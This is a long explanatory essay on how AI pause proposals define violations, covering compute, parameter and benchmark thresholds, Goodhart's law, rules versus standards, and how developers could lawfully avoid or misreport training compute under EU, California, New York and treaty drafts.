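# Defining a violation of an AI pause: why limits on training compute, parameters and benchmark scores can be gamed

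## What a pause forbids and how a violation is defined

An AI pause is an agreed or legally required halt to developing AI systems beyond a stated limit. Enforcing one requires a way to tell when a developer has broken it. Most proposals set a numerical limit on the computation used to train a system, the system's size, or its score on a standard test. Critics call these limits arbitrary and expect developers to build stronger systems while staying within them.

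The best-known call for a pause set no numerical limit on AI systems. In the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of March 22, 2023, the signatories asked all AI labs to stop for at least six months "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model. More than 27,000 people had signed by early May. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. They did not explain how to determine whether one system was more powerful than another.

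Nine days later the institute addressed the question in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It wrote that most researchers agree that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for how powerful the run is, so a pause "could, for example, apply to training runs exceeding some threshold", but it did not name the threshold. It also described the letter as a call to stop training models "larger than GPT-4", though a larger model is not always more powerful. Outsiders could not have worked out the limit, because OpenAI had published neither the size of GPT-4 nor the computation used to train it. These gaps did little harm to an appeal that the institute hoped would "channel the political will" for later measures, but they would make a treaty with the same wording nearly unenforceable.

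### How developers make a model, and what a rule can count

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which consist of simple, connected computing units. An adjustable number, called a parameter, sets the strength of each connection, and a model's size usually means the number of parameters it has. Training adjusts the parameters little by little to improve the model's output.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides AI development into stages. After collecting and cleaning the data, developers pretrain a language model by having it learn to predict text from an enormous corpus. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and it produces a base model with broad knowledge that isn't specialized for any task. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. Developers train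 it further on chosen examples, or they use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. Running the finished model is called inference. Inference also uses computation, and using more of it often improves the answers, since many recent models work through hard problems in written steps before they reply.

Most AI progress used to come from bigger models, more data and more pretraining. Since January 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used.

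The unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform roughly 10^15 of them per second. At that speed, one chip would take more than 300 years to perform 10^25 operations, and ten thousand chips with no wasted time would take about twelve days. FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOPS measures speed in operations per second, and some proposals limit speed instead of the total. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions both kinds of limit, with 10^20 FLOPS for a computing cluster and 10^25 FLOP for a training run as examples. A cluster running constantly at that speed limit would reach the training limit in a little over a day.

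A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. MMLU, one of the most widely used, consists of multiple-choice questions in subjects from chemistry to law, many at the level of an undergraduate exam. The score is the percentage of right answers.

### PauseAI's three conditions

PauseAI, a campaign group that wants an international treaty, has put numbers where the 2023 letter had a comparison. In the version of its proposal that PauseAI (2025) dated February 4 of that year, states would allow the training of general AI systems only if someone can guarantee their safety. A model counts as general if it meets any one of these conditions:

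- it has more than 10^12 (a trillion) parameters;
- its training uses more than 10^25 FLOP;
- its developer or the regulator would expect it to score above 86% on MMLU.

The wording changed within a few months. In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) gave the same limits on parameters and computation, but its capability condition covered any model "expected to exceed GPT-4", which raised the same difficulty as in 2023. The later figure of 86% is close to the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4, so the group seems to have expressed its old threshold as a number without changing it much.

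PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* explains that the rule has a condition on capabilities because better training data, better algorithms or better ways of running a model can make a small model dangerous too. Meeting any one of the conditions brings a model under the rule, so a developer has to stay under all of them, which closes some loopholes. But the rule also covers weak models, such as one with two trillion parameters that can do very little.

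The definition can also conflict with PauseAI's exemption for narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. If a model that only predicts the shapes of proteins used 2 × 10^25 FLOP in training, the compute threshold would classify it as a general system, even though it is narrow under the exemption. A regulator would need a separate test of generality to settle the case, and the proposal does not supply one.

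### The parts of a violation rule

Every rule of this kind is meant to prevent a harm that people fear, such as an engineered epidemic, large-scale cyberattacks or the loss of human control over AI. Nobody can measure the probability of such a harm directly, so the rule relies on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for dangerous capability. It also needs a threshold, the value of the proxy at which the rule starts to apply or at which a developer has broken it. A usable rule also specifies when the measurement happens and who decides what the result means.

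Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer computation as the proxy because frontier training requires it and regulators can act on it before any dangerous ability has appeared. They think tests of dangerous capabilities, which look more direct, can find only the dangers that testers have thought of. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk who refused to sign the 2023 letter because it asked for too little, raised a doubt that applies to every proxy. He wrote in TIME that the key thresholds "may not be obvious" and that nobody can calculate in advance what happens when. Even if computation correlated perfectly with capability, regulators would still not know at what amount of computation the danger starts.

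A threshold can define the violation itself, so that anyone who trains past, for example, 10^25 FLOP has broken the agreement. It can also trigger a duty, as it does in existing laws with compute thresholds, and then the violation is failing to carry out that duty. The draft treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) takes the second approach. Development above a compute threshold requires rigorous oversight, and an international network of AI safety institutes can order a pause if it finds the risks unacceptable. A developer can therefore exceed the threshold without violating the treaty. PauseAI wants both kinds of threshold, since its proposed agency would also have to approve training runs above a much smaller size, for which it suggests a billion parameters.

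When a limit can be checked depends heavily on the proxy it uses. Developers choose the number of parameters before training starts. They can plan the computation in advance and meter it during the run, and a limit on pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting text, would likewise rely on readings taken during the run. A benchmark score can be measured only once there is a model to test. PauseAI gets around this by using the word "expected", which makes the limit depend on a forecast and gives the developer a reason to forecast low. Suppose a company predicts 84% on MMLU, trains its model in good faith and gets 88%. PauseAI does not specify whether the company violated the pause when it began training, when it finished, or never.

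Testing a finished model avoids having to guess what it will be able to do. Under *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 scheme for frontier developers, companies test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a company finds some, it and other developers pause, and work resumes only once certain safety thresholds are met. These tests provide much better evidence than a forecast, but only after the dangerous model already exists.

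The proposals differ on who decides. The 2023 signatories addressed the labs first and governments second, while PauseAI would set up an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) combines FLOP thresholds with the tracking of AI chips. According to the *Summary* of that agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an executive council would approve inspections by unanimous consent. Its initial members would be the United States and China, so each would apparently have a veto.

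### Goodhart's law and four kinds of failure

A proxy can track danger well for years and stop doing so once a rule depends on it. The British economist Charles Goodhart argued in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a reliable statistical pattern is likely to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized the common wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." Tom and David Chivers give an example in *How to Read Numbers*, the British government's target of 100,000 COVID-19 tests a day. Officials first counted tests carried out and later counted the capacity to carry them out, and the number of useful tests fell far short of the announced figure.

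The same thing could happen to training computation. It has tracked capability because adding computation was for a long time a dependable way to get a more capable model. A cap gives developers a reason to look for other ways to increase capability. Computation may then predict capability less well in models built under the cap than in the models the rule-makers used to set it.

Thresholds also fail in ways that have nothing to do with pressure on the measure, and the remedies differ.

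A limit set in the wrong place fails from the first day, even if everyone acts in good faith. If states had adopted only the limit of 10^12 parameters, a well-trained model with a tenth as many could have been both dangerous and legal. The remedy is to move the limit or add another condition, as PauseAI did.

Lawful avoidance is gaming in the strict sense, because the developer keeps the measured quantity within the limit while defeating the limit's purpose. If a treaty counts only pretraining compute, a company can stop pretraining just short of the limit and spend the rest of its budget on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and an honest auditor would find no violation.

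In a concealed breach, the developer exceeds the limit and misreports the quantity, for instance by declaring 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that used 3 × 10^25. Inspection helps much more against this than better drafting does. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare inspection to a tax audit, which catches evasion after the fact. They add that inspectors need clear rules, without which they have "no way to know what counts as noncompliance".

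A threshold drifts when it loses its meaning as technology changes, without anyone trying to evade it. In 2023, the strongest model available scored 86% on MMLU. By early 2026, leading models scored above 90%, according to Bengio and colleagues. A fixed benchmark score therefore catches more models over time, including ones that are no longer exceptional. A fixed compute limit drifts the opposite way, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation.

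Avoidance and drift can be hard to tell apart. Developers moved effort into post-training and inference when no pause was in force, because it was worthwhile. Under a treaty that counted only pretraining, the same move would look like gaming, and an inspector would have no reliable way to learn the motive. Rule-makers would probably do better to ask whether the limit still restrains dangerous capability than who is to blame when it does not.

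### From pausing to pacing

Calls for a halt continued after 2023. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, reproduced in the list *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* Its signatories wanted a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities, until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. By the summer of 2026 another term, "pacing", had become common. It means deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI without necessarily halting it.

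The term "pacing" came from inside the industry. In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to reporters of "the need to pace it as the models get more capable" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The blogger thezvi attributed the breadth of support partly to this wording, since people could sign without believing that the time to slow down had come (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement decent but complained that it was "softpedaling"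 the danger.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs that exceed a certain level of capability, so somebody still has to specify and measure that level. Unlike a pause, which needs one threshold, pacing needs a series of thresholds with dates attached, or some measure of speed. Their plan starts with a temporary pause as a stopgap, then moves to limits on how companies divide their computing power or use AI in their research. They call all of these imperfect proxies for the real aim of lowering risk. Ideally, they would like a ceiling on the risk itself, judged by outside assessors, such as a rule that a company must incur less than a 1% existential risk per month. This would write the feared harm directly into the rule, but every finding of a violation would depend on an assessor's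 judgment, which they concede leaves the scheme more exposed to an incompetent or malicious government.

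## Is the choice of a number arbitrary?

A numerical limit removes the need for an assessor to judge each case, but somebody still has to choose the number. In 2023 President Biden ordered US developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a rule that President Trump later revoked. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25. Critics called such figures arbitrary. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, quoted in ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, wondered what would happen if 10^26 operations were needed to "cure cancer".

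The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, made the argument more carefully. She asked whether a model's risk changes at some "inflection point of compute", and found that no policy had justified 10^25 or 10^26 over a smaller or larger number. The reasoning has three steps:

1. A threshold is justified only if danger changes there.
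2. Nobody knows of a number at which danger changes.
3. Therefore every threshold is arbitrary.

The second step is hard to dispute. The physicist Anthony Aguirre came closest to naming such a number in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023). He suggested that 10^25 FLOP might mark the border between human-level and superhuman ability, because GPT-4 took roughly that much to train and matched typical people on many intellectual tasks. He also noted that a brain performing 10^16 operations per second would perform about 10^25 in thirty years. But the brain figure is a very rough estimate, and Aguirre conceded that the real threshold might lie at the next generation of models or the one after.

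The first step is much weaker. A pedestrian's risk of dying rises gradually with the speed of the car, without a jump at 50 km/h, and people don't suddenly acquire good judgment on their eighteenth birthday. Legislators can still defend a speed limit or an age of majority by showing that some line is better than none and that theirs falls within a sensible range.

A threshold can also mark the limit of the available evidence. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind a 2024 California bill that used 10^26, argued that developers had already tested the existing public models for highly hazardous capabilities, and that the threshold left those models out. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* made a similar case for a line between GPT-4's compute and the amount expected for GPT-5, with tests for every model above it. Such a line is useful even if danger doesn't jump at that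 point, because nobody has experience with the models above it.

### The value, the order of magnitude and the variable

People who call a threshold arbitrary may be objecting to its exact value, its order of magnitude, or the use of compute at all.

The exact value is usually arbitrary, but that matters little. Nobody can explain why a compute limit should be 10^25 FLOP and not 1.3 × 10^25, just as nobody can explain why a speed limit is 50 km/h and not 52. Any sharp limit can treat nearly identical cases differently, whether they are two training runs of almost the same size or two teenagers born a day apart, only one of whom is old enough to vote.

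An error in the order of magnitude is more serious, since a speed limit of 500 km/h would be useless in a town. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, but only 81 would exceed 10^26. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compared the thresholds by cost. He thought very few US companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, while many had spent more than $10 million. He therefore expected the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP to catch more companies than regulators anticipated.

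Traffic engineers can check a speed limit against crash records, and most disputes over the voting age are about a few years. AI regulators have no record of the catastrophes they want to prevent, and they also have to specify which harms a threshold is meant to address. Hooker points out that larger models produce more toxic text and leak more private data, but that these effects appear in models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. Both official thresholds are too high for those harms, even if they are suitable for preventing engineered epidemics.

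The third objection is that compute is the wrong thing to measure. Age is also a poor measure of judgment, since some sixteen-year-olds have better judgment than some adults. States still use age limits because testing every citizen's judgment would be expensive and easy to abuse. A proxy that gets many individual cases wrong can be worth using if it tracks the real concern well enough and the alternatives are worse. Whether compute meets those conditions is an empirical question that choosing a better number cannot settle.

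Some critics doubt that it does. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called models a poor target for regulation because powerful systems now combine several models with other software. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face told ABC News that a widely used product may affect society far more than an exploratory model and deserves the higher standard. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defended compute as one tool among many. They wanted capability thresholds to supplement it and called the debate over which is better "misguided".

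*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) collected responses to 98 statements from 166 experts in the autumn of 2024. Respondents generally agreed that thresholds should be justified, but disagreed about how to justify them and about the role of training compute. Most, however, thought that training compute alone should not determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk.

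That last finding is awkward for a pause. Most defenses of compute thresholds, including *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, concern triggers for duties such as reporting and evaluation, and these arguments may not be good enough to justify a prohibition. A developer whose harmless model triggers such a duty loses some time and money on tests, whereas a ban on the same model would keep everyone from having it.

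### Why a rough line can still be worth having

Legal scholars have long compared precise rules, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, with open-ended standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before anyone acts, while a judge decides the content of a standard afterwards.

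Rules are usually harder to write than standards, because lawmakers have to settle the details in advance. Standards are harder for people to interpret when they decide how to act, and for judges to apply. Kaplow argues that when people can easily find out what a rule requires of them, they are more likely to follow it. But a rule also prohibits some harmless acts and allows some harmful ones.

The 2023 letter's phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" is a standard, and a company learns exactly what it means only when somebody rules on its model. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the company can check its plans before it starts. This matters more for AI than for driving, because a ruling that a finished model was too dangerous may come too late. A clear limit also matters because the parties to a pause would be rival states with no judge they all trust. Scher and colleagues observe that treaties often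 use numerical caps to avoid disputes over wording. Their example is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, although a test of 151 kilotons is barely more dangerous than one of 149. Even with a number, the treaty entered into force only in 1990, after long arguments about how to verify the size of an explosion.

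A standard has some appeal here. Rules save the most effort when they govern millions of acts, such as car journeys, and there are far fewer frontier training runs. An agency could judge each run on its merits before it began, which would also avoid the problem of acting too late. So the case for a number rests less on saving effort than on predictability and the lack of trust between the parties.

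Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from how detailed a law should be. A rule can have several tiers and exceptions and still be settled in advance, so negotiators who dislike a single crude cutoff need not adopt a vague standard.

### How far apart the proposals are

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them. Four set no number because they focus on verification. The other four include *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's later *Keep the Future Human*, both from 2025. The table adds an earlier draft treaty for a global compute cap.

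| Proposal | Banned above (FLOP) | Licensed, regulated or monitored above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier draft treaty | 10^24 | 10^21 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| Aguirre's 2025 proposal | 10^27 | 10^25 |

The proposed thresholds for banning training runs differ by a factor of a thousand, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about a million dollars, and at the same price per FLOP a run of 10^27 would cost about a billion. Part of this gap comes from a disagreement about policy, since some drafters want to stop well short of the most advanced models and others would let developers go further. But Aguirre's figures give some support to critics who call the choice of number arbitrary. His 2023 essay argued for stopping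 at about the level of GPT-4, or 10^25 FLOP, and the ban he proposed two years later began at 10^27, a hundred times higher. The increase seems to reflect advances in the technology more than any discovery about where the danger lies.

Enforcement is another reason for negotiators to prefer one number over another. Koopmanschap and Barten find that data centers with at least about 10,000 H100 chips are mostly detectable if nobody is deliberately hiding them, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. At full speed, 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP but only a little over a day to reach 10^24. Many more facilities could therefore violate a low limit, including ones that inspectors would struggle to find.

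### MIRI's thresholds

MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would be legal under supervision. The developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute before starting, and American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would both have to approve in writing. The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, has a more lenient version in which a run is normally approved if the agency doesn't respond within thirty days. Runs below 10^22 would need no permission in either version.

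The separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP each and published many of them for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues see no practical way to stop people from using these models, so they would forbid only large modifications. Any further training of a model that predates the agreement would count as post-training.

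The thresholds also fit the draft's hardware limit, which would require any cluster of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, to be in a monitored facility. MIRI calculates that 16 of these chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore cross the lower threshold fairly easily, but crossing the upper one would be impractical.

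MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the ban starts so low. MIRI says "nobody knows" how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, an automated AI researcher or a model with any other notable dangerous ability. Researchers can predict from compute how well a model will predict text, but they cannot reliably infer from that what the model will be able to do. MIRI compares this to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, and says the right decision is to brake hard.

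MIRI also thought the leading models of the time might be close to some dangerous abilities. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. MIRI also expected that an agreement would take one or two years to come into effect, and that better algorithms would make a run of 10^24 FLOP more productive in the meantime. To leave a margin for this, it set the ban below the compute used for near-frontier models such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues point out that arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before. For example, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

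Uncertainty about how much training compute would be dangerous is a reason to set a limit, but it doesn't justify 10^24 FLOP any more than 10^20. MIRI doesn't set its limits lower because it does not want to catch hobbyists or ordinary computing by accident, and because models trained with 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed harmless. The result is a compromise, which MIRI calls its "current best guess". It describes the ban as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP will not be enough for a superintelligence, given the algorithms and data available before the agreement.

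### The cost of forbidding harmless work

MIRI believed that even the frontier models of the time were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. Its ban would therefore stop developers from training new models that are no more dangerous than dozens already in use. MIRI accepts that a threshold set too low "would leave a huge amount of value on the table". Scher and colleagues also list the loss of beneficial abilities as a drawback of their agreement.

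Aguirre has a partial answer to Horowitz's question about cancer. Many of the most useful scientific systems are narrow and need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, or roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP, which is below every threshold in the table. For larger projects, MIRI's draft would permit exceptions in areas such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. But a cure might require a general system, and somebody would have to decide which exceptions were safe, which is the kind of open-ended judgment that a number was supposed to make unnecessary.

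According to the precautionary argument, forbidding a training run is worthwhile if p × H is greater than B, where B is the benefit of the run, H is the size of the catastrophe it might cause, and p is the probability of that catastrophe. If B is a billion dollars and H is a quadrillion dollars, a ban is worthwhile whenever p exceeds one in a million. Nobody can say whether p is above or below that for a run of 10^24 FLOP. And if H is large enough, the inequality holds at almost any amount of compute, including amounts that everyone considers safe, so the precautionary argument still needs some estimate of p.

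The main evidence about p is experience with existing models. Developers had trained dozens of models above 10^24 FLOP without a catastrophe, which favors a limit near the tested models' compute over one far below it. MIRI can reply that tests miss abilities and that later algorithms will get more out of the same compute. Its case for such a low limit therefore depends heavily on a forecast of algorithmic progress, and less on the fog than its analogy suggests.

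Aguirre argues that moving too fast is a worse mistake than waiting too long, because humanity can still develop a technology later but may be unable to undo a disaster. He writes that after a delay "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". The exceptions would include people who die of diseases that a forbidden system might have helped to cure. His argument supports starting with a low threshold only if states can raise it once they learn that it is too strict. Under MIRI's draft, either the United States or China could veto a lasting increase.

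## Training compute: what is counted and what escapes the count

Two states can agree on a limit of 10^24 FLOP and still disagree about whether a developer has crossed it. They also need to agree on how to estimate the number of operations and which ones to count toward a model. Estimating is mostly a technical matter. Deciding which operations to count is harder and gives developers much more room to avoid the limit lawfully.

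### Two ways to estimate compute

Developers can use either of two methods, which appear in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). One starts from the design of the model. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training run, the total computation C is roughly

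C ≈ 6ND

For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The parameter count N should include only active parameters, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. A model that has 100 billion parameters but uses 20 billion for each token needs about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 20 billion.

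The other method starts from the hardware:

C = chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilization

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. It is well below 100% in practice because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 20 billion active parameters on 7.5 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (2 × 10^10) × (7.5 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer uses 1,000 H100 chips for 26 days, or about 2.25 million seconds, at 40% utilization. An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, so the hardware method gives 8.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The two estimates differ by about 1%.

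Real estimates often differ more. If utilization in this example were 50%, the hardware figure would rise to 1.1 × 10^24, and the developer would have broken a limit of 10^24. Developers also sometimes save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. The chips perform those extra operations, but 6ND leaves them out, and the Commission lets developers leave them out too.

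The Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. A developer that declares 9 × 10^23 FLOP could therefore have used 1.17 × 10^24 and still be within the margin. That margin does little harm when crossing the threshold only means more paperwork, but a ban would need a narrower one or a rule about which end of the range to compare with the threshold.

### Why regulators favor compute

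Heim and Koessler made the standard case for using compute as a trigger. A developer can estimate a run's compute before training starts, and has to plan it anyway because large runs cost millions of dollars. A high threshold also spares startups and university labs, because cost rises with compute. At $1.80 an hour for an H100, Heim and Koessler put a run of 10^25 operations at about $7 million and one of 10^26 at about $70 million. Outsiders can also check compute, since a cloud company can meter how much a customer uses without seeing the customer's code, data or model design.

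The link between compute and danger is weaker. Compute correlates with how well a model predicts text, which correlates with its capabilities, which correlate with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

They also consider training compute hard to game. With a given design and training method, a developer that uses less compute gets a weaker model, whereas it might lower a benchmark score without weakening the model much. But this argument applies to all the compute a developer uses, and a rule may count only part of it.

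Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pretraining compute, and in 2024 they had some good reasons. The research linking compute to performance was about pretraining, and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) usually added only about 1% more compute. The highest figure they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was about 14%. Measuring again after every round of fine-tuning seemed a lot of work for such a small correction.

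The growth of post-training has undermined that reasoning. In a 2025 study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues, including Heim, recommended counting by default all computation that directly contributes to updating a deployed model's parameters, with specific exclusions. They noted that if they had written a year earlier, "our recommendations would likely have been different".

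The fuller the count of training compute, the more private information outsiders need to check it. A cloud company can see that a customer used a million chip-hours, but not whether the customer trained one model, trained three, or ran a finished one. To add up a model's cumulative compute, an inspector has to know which earlier model each run started from and where the data came from. Developers also can't fully know the total in advance if they keep training a model after its release.

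### What the laws count

The EU's AI Act gives developers extra duties, such as testing models and reporting serious incidents, when a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk if the cumulative computation used for training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Act's explanatory text mentions pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training data produced by a model). In its guidelines, the Commission goes further and asks developers to count, as a general rule, all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

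Developers have to estimate the total before the main pretraining run and notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to cross the threshold. They can argue that their model is not among the most advanced, but the duties apply while the Commission considers this. Unlike PauseAI's definition, the guidelines also separate narrow models from general ones. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. But it makes an exception for models that do only a narrow set of tasks well, such as one trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech.

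The Commission can change the 10^25 figure without a new law. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but that it had not committed to doing so. Observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months.

California's SB 53, which is already in force, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

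The original bill for New York's RAISE Act also used 10^26 operations, but it applied only if the computation cost more than $100 million. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it also covered models distilled from such frontier models, meaning smaller models that had learned from the larger one or its outputs. Lawmakers then replaced the definition with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The new wording has no cost test and does not mention distillation. The governor signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

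New York's amended text, published by the State Senate, counts compute from the original training run and from any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. California's law presumably does too, since New York adopted its definition. The definition covers anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model, so a developer who abandons a run partway is still covered. Companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers, as the law firm DWT points out in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

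| Computation | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counted, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Generating public synthetic data | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Research experiments that yield only lessons for humans | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | Not counted | Not mentioned |
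| Training an existing model that the developer builds on | Counted | Counted as the original training run |

In all three jurisdictions, crossing the threshold triggers duties rather than a ban, so a counting error matters less than it would under a pause.

### Training in stages

Suppose a treaty forbids any training run above 10^24 FLOP. The developer in the earlier example has used 9 × 10^23 FLOP to train a model, and then trains it for two more stages of the same size. Each stage complies with the limit, but together they use 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, almost three times the limit. Under a cumulative limit, the developer would be in violation about a ninth of the way through the second stage, when the total passed 10^24 FLOP.

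Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examined this kind of avoidance while President Biden's order was still in force. They worried that a developer could start with a model below the 10^26 threshold and heavily fine-tune it into one that would have needed a report if trained in one go. The order did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted. The California bill of 2024, which the governor vetoed, apparently would have counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above the threshold.

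If a treaty counted all fine-tuning, someone who downloaded a model trained with 9.99 × 10^23 FLOP could break the ban with a small adjustment. By the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models, and most fine-tuning uses less than 1% of the original training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. The 15% applies to the total across all rounds, so a developer can't avoid it by splitting the work into ten rounds of 9%.

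The 15% figure comes from research on how a model's prediction error falls as compute rises. In the data used, the error varied by about 1% by chance, so the calculation uses a 2% improvement, which is large enough to be confident that it is real. Because the error falls in proportion to C^(−0.15), where C is compute, a 2% improvement requires multiplying compute by 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144. This 14.4% increase is rounded up to 15%.

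The calculation assumes that a unit of fine-tuning improves a model about as much as a unit of pretraining. That may be badly wrong for reinforcement learning on carefully chosen problems. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a fine-tuning method that drastically improved performance on some tasks for 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining cost. Their rule works well for detecting a second pretraining run under another name, but less well for detecting a small amount of training that makes a model much more dangerous.

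Reinforcement learning also makes training a model hard to separate from running it. The model generates many attempts at a problem, a scoring system rates them, and the developer updates the parameters to make good attempts more likely. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the 20-billion-parameter model uses 4 × 10^23 FLOP to generate 10 trillion tokens. Updating the model on only a tenth of those tokens uses another 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A rule that counted only the updates would miss more than three-quarters of the computation. The Commission's general rule seems to include generating the attempts, but the Commission excludes the computation used to train separate scoring models.

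### When another company continues the training

A treaty could count training compute per run, per company or per model. The three-stage example shows why counting per run fails, and counting per company fails if a different company carries out each stage. The compute therefore has to be counted per model, with the total carried over when the trained parameters pass to a new owner.

The EU does this only in part. The Commission includes the earlier training when a developer builds on existing parameters. But a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for it only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. The Commission reasons that smaller changes are unlikely to alter a model's risks significantly,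 and it says in its *General FAQ* that most modifications will fall below the cutoff.

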